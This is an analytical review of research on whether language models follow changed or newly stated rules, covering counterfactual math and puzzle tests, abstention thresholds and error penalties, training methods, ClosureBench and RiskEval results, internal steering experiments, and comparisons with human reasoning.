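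Lewis and Mitchell's results also show that trouble with counting doesn't fully explain the models' errors. Their simplest puzzles depend on neighbouring letters, and the models could usually name a letter's neighbour when asked directly. The same paper tested grids of digits with one entry missing, which don't require counting through an unfamiliar alphabet. Moving the gap from the bottom-right corner to another position sharply reduced the models' accuracy but left people's unchanged. However, replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either group, so unfamiliar material doesn't always cause trouble.

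The dispute is partly about what should count as the skill. Webb and colleagues want to measure analogical reasoning apart from counting. They compare the altered alphabet to a test that makes unrelated demands on young children or animals, such as remembering complicated instructions. Lewis and Mitchell want to know whether a model's performance carries over to unfamiliar versions of a task, and for that purpose failures caused by counting still matter. Lewis and Mitchell's later paper doesn't settle this, because they deliberately left out step-by-step prompts and models trained to reason.

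### Rewriting the rules of mathematics

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Developers use RL to train models that reason at length. The researchers used it to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

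They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some of the test problems. For each problem, Gemini identified a mathematical rule, replaced it with a false one stated in the problem, and worked out a new solution. The smaller model's accuracy was 64.2 per cent on ordinary problems and 36.0 per cent on the rewritten ones. The larger model's fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent. The paper describes three of the failures in detail.

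| Stated rule | Problem | Answer under the stated rule | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract before multiplying and dividing | (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x = 0 | 3 | 1 |
| To count a number's divisors, add one to each exponent in its prime factorisation, then add the results instead of multiplying them | 12, which is 2² × 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Speed is time divided by distance | 120 km in 2 hours | 1/60 | 60 |

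Each of the model's answers is what the ordinary rule gives. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because adding 3 and 2 is no harder than multiplying them. These answers are therefore clearer evidence that the model returned to the usual rule than the base-nine accuracy figures are.

Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that the models consistently recite memorised rules instead of reasoning from new ones. Three examples can't establish that, and the models got more than a third of the rewritten problems right. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers matched the ordinary rule, which would have been easy to count because the original problems come with answers. It doesn't report a comprehension check either.

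Faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the drop. Three doctoral students reviewed 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93 per cent unambiguous and 95 per cent solvable, but their criteria didn't include whether Gemini's answer was correct. The published solution to the speed problem gives its answer in kilometres per hour, although time divided by distance is measured in hours per kilometre.

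The results don't show whether reinforcement learning made the models more rigid, because the paper doesn't report how the same models scored on the rewritten problems before that training. They are also a poor guide to the frontier models of 2026. Chen and colleagues tested only small models this way, and GPT-4's low scores on base-nine sums and letter puzzles are from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 improved greatly on the sums when the prompt included worked examples, and on the puzzles when it could reason at length and run code, which current models often do without being asked. Current models could therefore score far higher on the same tests.

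## Can training or an outside check make answers follow the stated rule?

One way to get a model to follow a changed rule is to train it on prompts that state different rules, with the answers each one requires. The important test is then a rule that wasn't in the training, because a model can learn what to do at a threshold of 0.9 without learning what the number means. Another way is to have the model give an answer and estimate the chance that it's correct, and have an ordinary program apply the rule.

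### Training on stated thresholds

Moon tried the first approach on the released OLMo 3 7B model, which had barely responded to the threshold in his main experiment. He estimated the model's chance of correctly answering each of 2,276 trivia questions, then trained it to answer when the estimate was above the threshold in the prompt and to reply "I don't know" otherwise. The training prompts used only two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. He later trained another version with four. The table shows the share of test questions each version answered.

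| Stated threshold | Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 (%) | Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 (unseen) | 64 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 1 (unseen) | 5 (unseen) |

A threshold of 0.3 is less strict than 0.5, so the first version should have answered at least as many questions at 0.3, but it answered about half as many. It did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose above 0.5, but a model that had learned "abstain unless the number is 0.5" would produce nearly the same figures. The training data may have encouraged that rule, because only 3.3 per cent of the training questions called for an answer at 0.9, one of the two thresholds used in training. That threshold therefore amounted to an instruction to abstain.

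The trained behaviour also depended on the wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the trained model's coverage at 0.75 rose from 1 per cent to 93–94 per cent. The untrained model answered 97 per cent of questions with the same line, so the request for brevity undid nearly all the effect of the training. When he stated the rule as a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points for a wrong answer, the trained model answered between 32 and 42 per cent of questions, and slightly more with the 4-point penalty than with the 1-point penalty.

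The four-threshold version did better. It declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on only 0.1 per cent of questions, compared with 14.6 per cent for the two-threshold version. It also scored better than always abstaining at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training. But it failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to match the training rule for that threshold more closely than the rules for the neighbouring trained thresholds.

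The model may have failed here because its cut-off moved with the threshold but was too strict. From 0.5 upwards it answered fewer questions than the training rule allowed, so its decisions at 0.6, for example, could resemble the rule's decisions at 0.7. The line asking for brevity still raised its coverage at 0.75 to 93 per cent, so training on more thresholds didn't make it less sensitive to wording. Moon trained this version only once and on 50 per cent more examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement.

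The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, its average score per question rose from −0.054 to 0.088, where always abstaining scores zero. Qwen also had more to learn from, since answering was the correct choice on 29 per cent of its training questions at 0.9. As a control, Moon trained each model on decisions based on another model's estimates. Qwen chose better when trained on its own estimates, but OLMo 3 did not. Apparently OLMo 3 had learned which questions are generally hard, while Qwen had learned something about what it knew itself. This result comes from one training run and 500 test questions, and a positive score at a single threshold doesn't show that Qwen's answers would change correctly as the threshold changes.

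### Applying the threshold outside the model

An external threshold leaves the comparison to a program. Moon's version has four steps:

1. The model answers the question, with an instruction never to abstain.
2. In a new conversation, the model judges whether that answer is correct, and the program records the probability it gives to "True".
3. The program converts this raw probability into a more realistic one, using questions whose correct answers are known.
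4. The program gives the answer if the converted probability is above the threshold, and abstains otherwise.

The third step is called recalibration. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.95 for a group of answers, but only 60 per cent of them are correct. Recalibration turns 0.95 into 0.6, so the program gives these answers at a threshold of 0.5 and withholds them at 0.75. In symbols, if r is the raw probability and g the conversion, the program answers when

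g(r) > t.

Neither r nor g depends on the threshold t, so raising t can remove answers but never add them. Coverage therefore can't increase as t rises, whatever the model does.

Moon compared this method with the prompt that names "I abstain" as a possible reply, using the same 12 checkpoints and 500 questions. The table shows average scores per question, with error penalties of 1, 3 and 9 at the three thresholds.

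| Threshold | External: answered (%) | External: correct when answered (%) | External: score | Prompt naming "I abstain": score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 | 71 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 82 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 89 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

The external threshold clearly scored higher at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to be sure of. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions, not from choosing better which ones to answer. When Moon compared the two methods on equal numbers of answers, he found no clear difference in accuracy. Much of the possible gain was also not achieved. A perfect judge, which gave every correct answer and withheld every wrong one, would have scored about 0.47 at every threshold.

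These results depend on recalibrating with questions similar to the test questions. Moon took both sets from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. When he recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the program answered 29 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had always abstained. It was too confident, presumably because answers with the same raw probability were less often correct on PopQA. When he recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, which lowered its score less. It still scored better than the prompt at a threshold of 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75.

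These models needed recalibration, because their raw probabilities gave a score well below zero at 0.75. But recalibration may require only a modest number of labelled questions. For the released OLMo 3, a separate measure of the score at 0.75 was still negative with 100 labelled questions and slightly positive with 200.

Wang and colleagues applied an external rule to larger models without recalibration. They took the confidence each model had stated on Humanity's Last Exam and calculated the score it would have received if a program had used that confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. GPT-5-mini's score, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled so that the largest penalties don't dominate, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten models' scores rose, by 0.31 to 0.69.

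Most of this gain came from answering fewer questions. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of only about 51 per cent. Its score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, close to the zero it would get by never answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score remained at −0.462 because it had stated high confidence in many wrong answers. The program applied the rule correctly in both cases, so the remaining losses came from the confidence estimates.

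Training can improve those estimates while a program still compares them with the threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to accurately estimate the probability that its answers to mathematics problems were correct. On SimpleQA, which was outside its training data, its probabilities were about as accurate as those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Moon reports that, in the same study, the model's own decisions stayed insensitive to a threshold in the prompt.

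*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains confidence scores against several error tolerances at once. The reward depends on whether a score puts the answer on the right side of each cut-off, so that users with different tolerances can share one model. This kind of training can fail completely. When Moon trained OLMo 3 to state its confidence more accurately, two of the three runs produced a model that gave nearly every answer a confidence of 29 per cent.

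### Penalising errors during training

Reinforcement learning can also train a model's decision whether to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, and trained a separate model for each value of λ. They started with Qwen3-1.7B and Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always tells the truth and who always lies.

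With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 per cent of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2 per cent. With a penalty of 10, it briefly abstained on 97 per cent of the easier puzzles during training. It then went back to answering most of those while still declining nearly all the harder ones, so it had evidently learned to tell the two apart rather than just abstain more.

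The method also worked on harder problems from MATH, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent and raised abstentions from almost none to 34.39 per cent. Correct answers fell from about 89 to 63 per cent, which is a heavy loss if errors matter little. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 10, the model trained with the penalty of 10 gains about 35 points per 100 questions, while the model trained without a penalty loses about 25. A training penalty of 1 reduced correct answers much less, to 87.6 per cent, with 6.25 per cent wrong.

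Each of these models has a single penalty built in, so a different penalty requires a different model. To avoid this, Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 stated in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. It was weak even at the penalties used in training. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. The researchers suggest that the changing penalty partly acted as noise during training, so the model learned behaviour suited to the average.

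Separate training runs don't give precise control either. The Knights and Knaves model trained with an error penalty of 20 abstained on everything. This was a poor response to the penalty, because always abstaining scores zero, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points when scored with a penalty of 20. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of how error penalties can cause a model to always abstain.

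*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar jump when the reward for abstaining changes. Correct answers earned 1 and errors −1, and each model had its own reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering pays when the chance of being correct is above

(1 + a) / 2.

When the reward for abstaining, a, was −1, abstaining was no better than being wrong, and the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a model should abstain only when its chance of being correct is below 5 per cent, yet coverage dropped sharply. Rewards of −0.75, −0.5 and 0 correspond to thresholds of 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent, but the models with those rewards abstained at similar rates instead of abstaining more as the threshold rose.

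For a user who needs only one penalty, a model trained for that penalty may be the best choice. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, models with a built-in penalty scored higher than another trained model with a threshold applied to its stated confidence, especially when the penalty for errors was high.

### Training with new labels and changed conditions

An earlier method was designed to make models rely less on their usual labels. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on classification tasks with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They removed the instructions, so a model could work out the task only from the labelled examples in the prompt.

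They then tested the models on new tasks with the usual labels swapped, although the training had never included swapped labels. Accuracy rose by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 percentage points for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Before the training, the models had scored far below chance because they kept using the ordinary labels. Afterwards, their average was not significantly better than random guessing, so a model could have made the same gain by no longer favouring the ordinary labels and guessing at random. On three of the datasets, the trained models scored well above chance, so they followed the new labels at least some of the time. The examples only implied the rule, though, so the result doesn't show that the models would follow a rule stated in words.

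Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, trained a model on pairs of examples that differ in one condition. The model, based on Qwen3-4B, scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. One version encodes each action separately from the situation and rules, so that it can store and reuse the result. This saves time, but it reduced the model's accuracy at picking the action a rule required. With 17 actions to choose from, accuracy was 24 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a version that read everything together.

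To restore the lost ability, the researchers trained the model on pairs of situations that call for different actions under the same policy. For example, the policy is to release a payment unless the request missed the deadline, in which case the model should deny it. The request is on time in one version and late in the other. After training, the model got both versions right in 98.7 per cent of 150 new pairs, compared with 30 per cent before. It also did well on reworded rules and answered between 73 and 100 per cent of questions correctly on two types of rule that weren't in the training.

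Rajput and colleagues decline to call this rule-following, because the pairs change the situation but not the policy. A model that learned to choose "deny" whenever a request is late would get both versions right without reading the policy. A tester could rule this out by keeping the request late and changing the policy so that late requests are approved. The researchers describe this test as decisive but hadn't run it. They also propose deleting the rule or replacing it with one from another question, which should lower accuracy if the model depends on the rule.

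Results on rules written by people are another reason for caution. On 36 short questions, the model got 50 per cent right both before and after the special training, while the version that read everything together got 86 per cent. On 29 longer questions, the model's score rose from 41 to 48 per cent after the training, which is only two more correct answers.

### Testing trained models on unseen rules

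Lai and colleagues use groups of four questions that pair each of two rules with each of two situations, so the rule can change while the situation stays the same. A situation is three whole numbers, x, y and z, each between −12 and 12. A rule is a formula that combines x with y, combines y with z, and then combines the two results. Each step can add, subtract, multiply, take the larger value or take the smaller value. In the simplest task, the correct answer is "yes" if the final result is above zero and "no" otherwise. For example, if x = 2, y = 3 and z = −1, then x + y is 5 and y × z is −3. The answer is "yes" if the rule takes the larger of these and "no" if it takes the smaller.

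Two formulas can look different but always give the same result, so the researchers compared the formulas over all 15,625 possible sets of three numbers and kept equivalent ones out of the rules reserved for testing. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,880 questions per run, using two sets of training rules, then tested it on the reserved rules.

| Test questions | Single answers correct, before and after training (%) | All four correct, before and after training (%) |
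|---|---|---|
| Training rules, new numbers | 36.3 → 75.4 | 0.0 → 35.9 |
| Reserved rules | 38.1 → 57.1 | 0.0 → 9.6 |

Training clearly improved single answers under unseen rules, but only by about half as much as under practised rules. The model rarely got all four answers in a group right under unseen rules, and did so only about a third of the time under practised ones.

Some of the gain on reserved rules may come from applying an old rule without reading the new one, since two different rules often give the same answer. The researchers matched each reserved rule with the training rule that agreed with it most often, then separated the questions where the two agreed from those where they conflicted.

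| Reserved-rule questions | First set of training rules (%) | Second set of training rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest training rule gives the same answer | 40.8 → 70.9 | 42.5 → 70.7 |
| Closest training rule gives a different answer | 34.5 → 32.1 | 31.1 → 43.7 |

After training, accuracy rose by about 30 points on questions where the old and new rules gave the same answer. On questions where the answers conflicted, it fell slightly with one set of training rules and rose by about 13 points with the other. The conflicting questions are the better test of whether the model used the new rule, because following the old one gives a different answer. The gain with the second set suggests that training can teach a small model to apply new formulas to some extent, but the drop with the first shows that this isn't guaranteed. In groups where all four answers conflicted, the models got all four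 right 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time, although there were only a few dozen such groups.

Of these methods, only the external threshold guarantees that answers change in the right direction for any number, because the program makes the comparison. Training OLMo 3 on four thresholds carried over to numbers in between when the wording stayed the same, but training on two didn't reliably carry over. Qwen2.5-7B improved at the one unseen threshold with a reported score. Error penalties had a large effect only when each model had its own fixed penalty. Lai and colleagues' training carried over to some new rules, but much less reliably to rules that contradicted the old ones. Symbol tuning made models rely less on their default labels, but they still didn't follow swapped labels consistently. Rajput and colleagues' pairs don't show whether their model would respond to a new rule.

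## What does an unchanged answer show about the rule a model applies?

When a model gives the same answer under two rules that call for different ones, at least one answer is wrong, but the pair doesn't show why. The table lists five possible explanations, each with an example and a control (an extra test that helps distinguish it from the others).

| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
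| The model did not take in the new rule | It overlooks the sentence that calls the timetable complete | Ask a comprehension check, such as "If a train is not on this timetable, does it run?" |
| It took in the rule but could not carry it out | The timetable has 300 entries, and the model can't tell whether the 10:15 is among them | Do the difficult step for it, for example by adding "The 10:15 is not listed" |
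| It reverted to its default rule | It answers "unknown" about every missing train, whatever the prompt says | Find the default by leaving the rule out, then count how many wrong answers match it |
| Both rules give the same answer on its own beliefs | It is 95 per cent sure of an answer, so it should give that answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 alike | State the probability in the prompt instead of relying on the model's estimate |
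| The reply format or the grader hid the change | It explains that the train doesn't run, but the scoring program records "unknown" | Read a sample of replies and score them in a second way |

A model that overlooks the new rule will probably fall back on its default, so it would give the same wrong answers as a model that understands the new rule but still applies its default. Only the comprehension check can distinguish the two cases.

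A model that has trouble carrying out a rule usually makes more varied mistakes than one that returns to its default. The tester can also check whether help with the difficult step corrects the answer. If the model understands that the timetable is complete and still answers "unknown" after reading that the 10:15 isn't listed, the problem wasn't searching the timetable. Both explanations can be true, because a model may revert to its default only when the new rule becomes hard to apply. Its errors would then match the default, but help would still correct them.

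A model's beliefs matter most when the rule refers to the model's own chance of being correct, and much less in the timetable example, where the prompt supplies all the facts.

The measured abstention rate can depend heavily on the grader. Moon counted abstentions both by having a language model judge the content of each reply and by using a simple program to look for a phrase such as "I abstain" in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, the language model counted 20 per cent of replies as abstentions, while the program counted 1 per cent. A program that misses most abstentions is unlikely to detect a change in how often a model abstains.

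To find out which method to trust, Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with the final labels 97.1 per cent of the time and the program 83.8 per cent. On the other 60, where the two methods had disagreed, the language model matched the final labels 86.7 per cent of the time and the program 10 per cent.

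### When a rule becomes local

Several models in *ClosureBench* treated missing facts as false when the whole record was complete, but often went back to answering "unknown" when only part of it was. Mistral Medium 3.5 is the clearest case. When the list of which kinds of fact were complete changed during a conversation, it changed its answer every time it needed to, but often failed to keep a "false" answer that was still correct.

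A model that ignored the rule altogether could not have made the required changes. Beliefs about the service or the hospital in the question don't explain the errors, because the same model answered "false" about the same missing facts when told that everything was complete. Unreadable replies, which Belardinelli and colleagues scored as wrong, don't explain them either, because a formatting problem should have appeared under all three rules, and the errors occurred mainly under the local one.

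The remaining explanations are that the model didn't take in the partial list, didn't find the relevant entry, or reverted to "unknown" whenever any part of the record was incomplete. Asking the model directly whether "permission to deploy" is on the list would check its comprehension.

To separate the other two, a tester could start with a list of all five kinds of fact and remove the irrelevant ones one at a time. The correct answer would stay "false" throughout. A model that switched to "unknown" as soon as the first entry disappeared would seem to treat any incomplete list as empty. If the model did well with one entry and badly with four, it would seem to have trouble searching the list. *ClosureBench* doesn't include this sequence, so its results can't distinguish the two.

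### When flat abstention may follow the rule

When the prompt included the line naming "I abstain", the released OLMo 3 7B model declined nearly every question at every threshold. The model would still be following the rule if it estimated that its answers to 483 of the 500 questions each had less than a 50 per cent chance of being correct, even though about 155 of those answers (32 per cent) were right. A model can follow the rule perfectly with poor estimates, because the rule covers only how the model acts on them.

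Low confidence can explain the flat abstention in one version of the prompt, but not the model's behaviour as a whole. When Moon asked the model how confident it was in its answers, it gave figures close to 100 per cent. If it had used those figures to decide whether to answer, it should have answered almost everything. When the prompt lacked the line naming the reply, the model abstained less as the threshold rose, which no fixed set of beliefs can explain. It also responded only weakly to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability himself.

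Moon's lowest threshold with the line was 0.5. Keeping the line but stating a much lower threshold would be a sharper test. If a model following the rule assigned most of its answers about a one-in-three chance of being correct, it would abstain on them at 0.5 but give them at 0.1. Declining nearly everything at 0.1 would fit the rule only if the model assigned almost every answer less than a 10 per cent chance, although about a third were correct.

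### Why failure and success are not equally informative

A wrong answer to a core item shows that the model didn't correctly apply the stated rule to that item. One error may be a slip, but repeated errors show that the model doesn't apply the rule reliably to items of that kind. It may still be able to apply the rule in other settings, and the errors don't show which rule it used instead.

A correct answer shows less, because many different rules can produce it. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example of this in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose, as in the summary by Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, that you have so far added only numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which Kripke writes as ⊕:

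x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If asked for 68 + 57, you would answer 125. The sceptic replies that if you meant quus all along, a function that agrees with addition on every sum you have ever done, the answer that fits your past use is 5. In a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says the difficulty is that past use supplies "only a finite number of examples".

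According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke's sceptic asks whether any fact about a person's behaviour or mind makes it true that they meant addition by "plus". The sceptic's doubt is not about bad memory or mistakes in arithmetic. A tester can leave this deeper question open, but still has the practical problem that a finite set of answers fits many rules. If 20 untested items have two possible answers each, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer them, all compatible with the results so far.

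Most of those rules are as strange as quus and not worth worrying about, but some are quite ordinary. For example, a model that treats every partial list in *ClosureBench* as empty gives wrong answers only on the local items where the relevant kind of fact is on the list. On a benchmark without those items, it would get a perfect score.

A tester can't rule out every alternative rule, but can choose items on which the most likely alternatives would give wrong answers. Adding more items of the same sort helps less. Even a perfect score on 192 randomly chosen scenarios would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of about 1.5 per cent on similar scenarios. It wouldn't show how the model handles scenarios of a different kind, just as a thousand more sums using numbers below 57 wouldn't distinguish plus from quus.

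### Do models lack "strategic agency"?

In RiskEval, models kept answering very hard questions as the stated penalty for errors rose to 100, even when abstaining was the better choice given the confidence they reported. Wang and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that current models lack the "strategic agency" to turn uncertainty into sensible decisions.

The wording of the prompt may offer a narrower explanation. The prompt listed the scores for a correct answer, an error and an abstention, followed by the instruction to "provide your best answer". A model could reasonably take this as a request to answer rather than abstain. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because behaviour hardly changed when a second version included an instruction to abstain if not confident enough. But the second version kept the request for a best answer, and neither version included a confidence threshold.

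This omission was deliberate, because Wang and colleagues wanted to see whether models would adjust their own decisions rather than follow a threshold worked out for them. Each answer therefore depends on the model taking in the penalty, calculating a threshold, estimating its chance of being correct and comparing the two. RiskEval separates the model that answers, the model that extracts its decision and the model that grades it, but it has no separate question about the scoring rule. It would have helped to ask the model "How many points do you lose for an error?" and "Should you answer if you are 80 per cent sure?"

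An answer might also stay unchanged because the model's stated confidence is lower than the probability it acts on. The researchers use stated confidence as a stand-in for belief, but they acknowledge that some internal probability may fit a model's decisions better. That probability would have to be at least 99 per cent to justify answering at a penalty of 100. It seems unlikely that the models were so sure of nearly every answer on Humanity's Last Exam, especially as most of their average stated confidences were below 90 per cent. Supplying the probability in the prompt would remove the doubt about which probability to use.

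The grading may also have missed some hesitation. The extracting model had to find each reply's "final committed answer" and record an abstention only if the reply declined to answer. A reply that recommended abstaining but added a best guess could be recorded as either an answer or an abstention. Reading a sample of replies at low and high penalties would show whether the models started to hedge as the penalty rose, without formally abstaining.

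Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the flat results to a built-in preference for answering. This explanation fits the evidence better than a lack of strategic agency. The two differ because a model with a strong default may still adapt when the prompt is clearer, while a model that lacked the ability would not. GPT-5-mini responded strongly to the instruction to guess on SimpleQA, which shows that its decision to answer isn't fixed, but not that it weighs the penalties for wrong answers well.

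### The two results for Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick's results are the best reason to doubt such a general conclusion. Its core switch accuracy in *ClosureBench* was 99.31 per cent, but its policy consistency in RiskEval (the share of decisions that fit its stated confidence) was only 0.274 on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more.

*ClosureBench* also tested which action Maverick would choose. In the version where the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, Maverick chose correctly on all 960 prompts in all three runs. It could therefore follow a stated rule when choosing an action, including when the facts and the rule required it to ask for more information.

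Unlike the other test, RiskEval requires the model to judge its own accuracy and work out a threshold. The tests may also make the model override different defaults, since a model used to answering exam questions has to give up the answer it has just found. Any of these differences could explain the gap. To narrow down the cause, a tester could give Maverick the RiskEval questions with both the threshold and the probability of being correct, then remove one at a time.

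Maverick's policy consistency averaged over all penalties was much higher, at 0.712. This is weak evidence of partial success, because "always answer" and "answer when the expected score favors it" agree on most questions at low penalties. The two rules differ only at higher penalties, much as plus and quus give different results only once a number reaches 57.

Only Maverick appears in both studies, so we can't tell whether other models show the same gap. But its results show that a model that does well with one kind of rule may not do well with another.

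### Evidence from inside models

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the point where an instruction takes effect. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, using what amounts to a rule-change test. The prompt states that the capital of France is London, then asks for the capital of France. One version tells the model to answer only from the text, and the other tells it to ignore the text. The correct answers are "London" and "Paris" respectively. They count a question as correct only if the model gets both versions right, so their measure is switch accuracy for two rules.

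After training on this task, versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B got about 85 to 95 per cent of pairs right. The researchers then ran the trained Llama model on both versions of a prompt and copied some of its internal activity from one run into the other. The model processes text through a series of layers, and copying the output of one component in layers 12 to 16, at the last position in the prompt, was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The answer taken from the text became likely only after layer 24, so the model seems to have represented which source to use before it retrieved the answer.

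The researchers next looked for a simple internal switch. The model's state at layer 16 is a long list of numbers, h. They found a direction u, with length 1, along which the two instructions produced different values. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and changed only that part of the state:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu.

The middle term removes the state's existing component along u, and the last term adds a chosen amount, c. Setting c to 6 made the model answer from the text, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. The trained model got 83 per cent of pairs right this way, compared with 95 per cent with the written instruction.

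The result for the ordinary chat version of Llama, without the special training, is more informative about unchanged answers. With the same direction and no written instruction, it got 73 per cent of pairs right, well above its score when the prompt stated the instruction in words. It could evidently give both answers to many questions on which the written instruction had failed to make it switch, so a lack of ability can't explain those failures. The written instruction had not moved the internal state far enough, which would leave a model giving its usual answer even though it could give the other.

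Minder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.908, across the versions of Llama they tested, between pair accuracy and how far apart the two instructions pushed the state along this direction. In versions that did badly, the two instructions left the state at nearly the same point along it. The correlation alone doesn't show what caused the failures, but the steering experiment makes it plausible that the direction plays a causal role.

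Wording mattered here too. A model trained with the written instructions did poorly when the prompt expressed the same choice as a "context weight" of 0 or 1, although training on the numbers carried over well to the written instructions. Both the training and the steering worked better when the model could copy its answer from the text than when the text changed only one step of a calculation, for example by saying that 5 + 1 = 8 and asking for (5 + 1)/2.

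This switch concerns only the choice between the text and memory. Minder and colleagues leave open whether it affects other kinds of instruction, so a similar direction may not control how a model treats missing facts or penalties. But the method would suit *ClosureBench*. If copying internal activity from a closed-world prompt into a local one changed "unknown" to the correct "false", the model must have been able to give that answer, and the local rule had not elicited it.

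### How people respond to changed instructions

Psychologists have run similar tests on people. In *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001), Lance Rips asked people to judge the same arguments by two standards. An argument is deductively correct if its conclusion must be true when its premises are, and inductively strong if its premises make the conclusion likely. "If a car hits a wall, it speeds up; this car hits a wall; so it speeds up" is deductively correct but absurd. "This car hits a wall, so it stops" is convincing, even though the premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion.

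For some pairs of arguments, people accepted the first more often when asked whether the arguments were correct, but the second more often when asked whether they were strong. Someone who had only become stricter would accept both arguments less often, but would still accept the same one more often. A reversal is therefore better evidence of a change of rule than a fall in the number of arguments accepted.

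Lai and colleagues use groups of four questions, which pair two rules with two situations and can reveal the same kind of reversal in a model. A model that only became more likely to give a particular answer could not get all four right.

However, people don't change their answers every time an instruction changes. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and models instructions that didn't fit the task. When the instruction was irrelevant, people ignored it and did the underlying task well, as models did. When it was deliberately misleading and asked for a different task, people followed it, but models generally did not.

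An unchanged answer can therefore be a sensible response to an instruction that looks like a mistake, and a tester shouldn't count it as a failure without checking how people read the same prompt. The result for misleading instructions is harder to explain this way, because people understood the prompt and did what it asked. Neither *ClosureBench* nor RiskEval included human participants, so we don't know how many people would also answer "unknown" when a fact is missing and the relevant entry is somewhere on a partial list.
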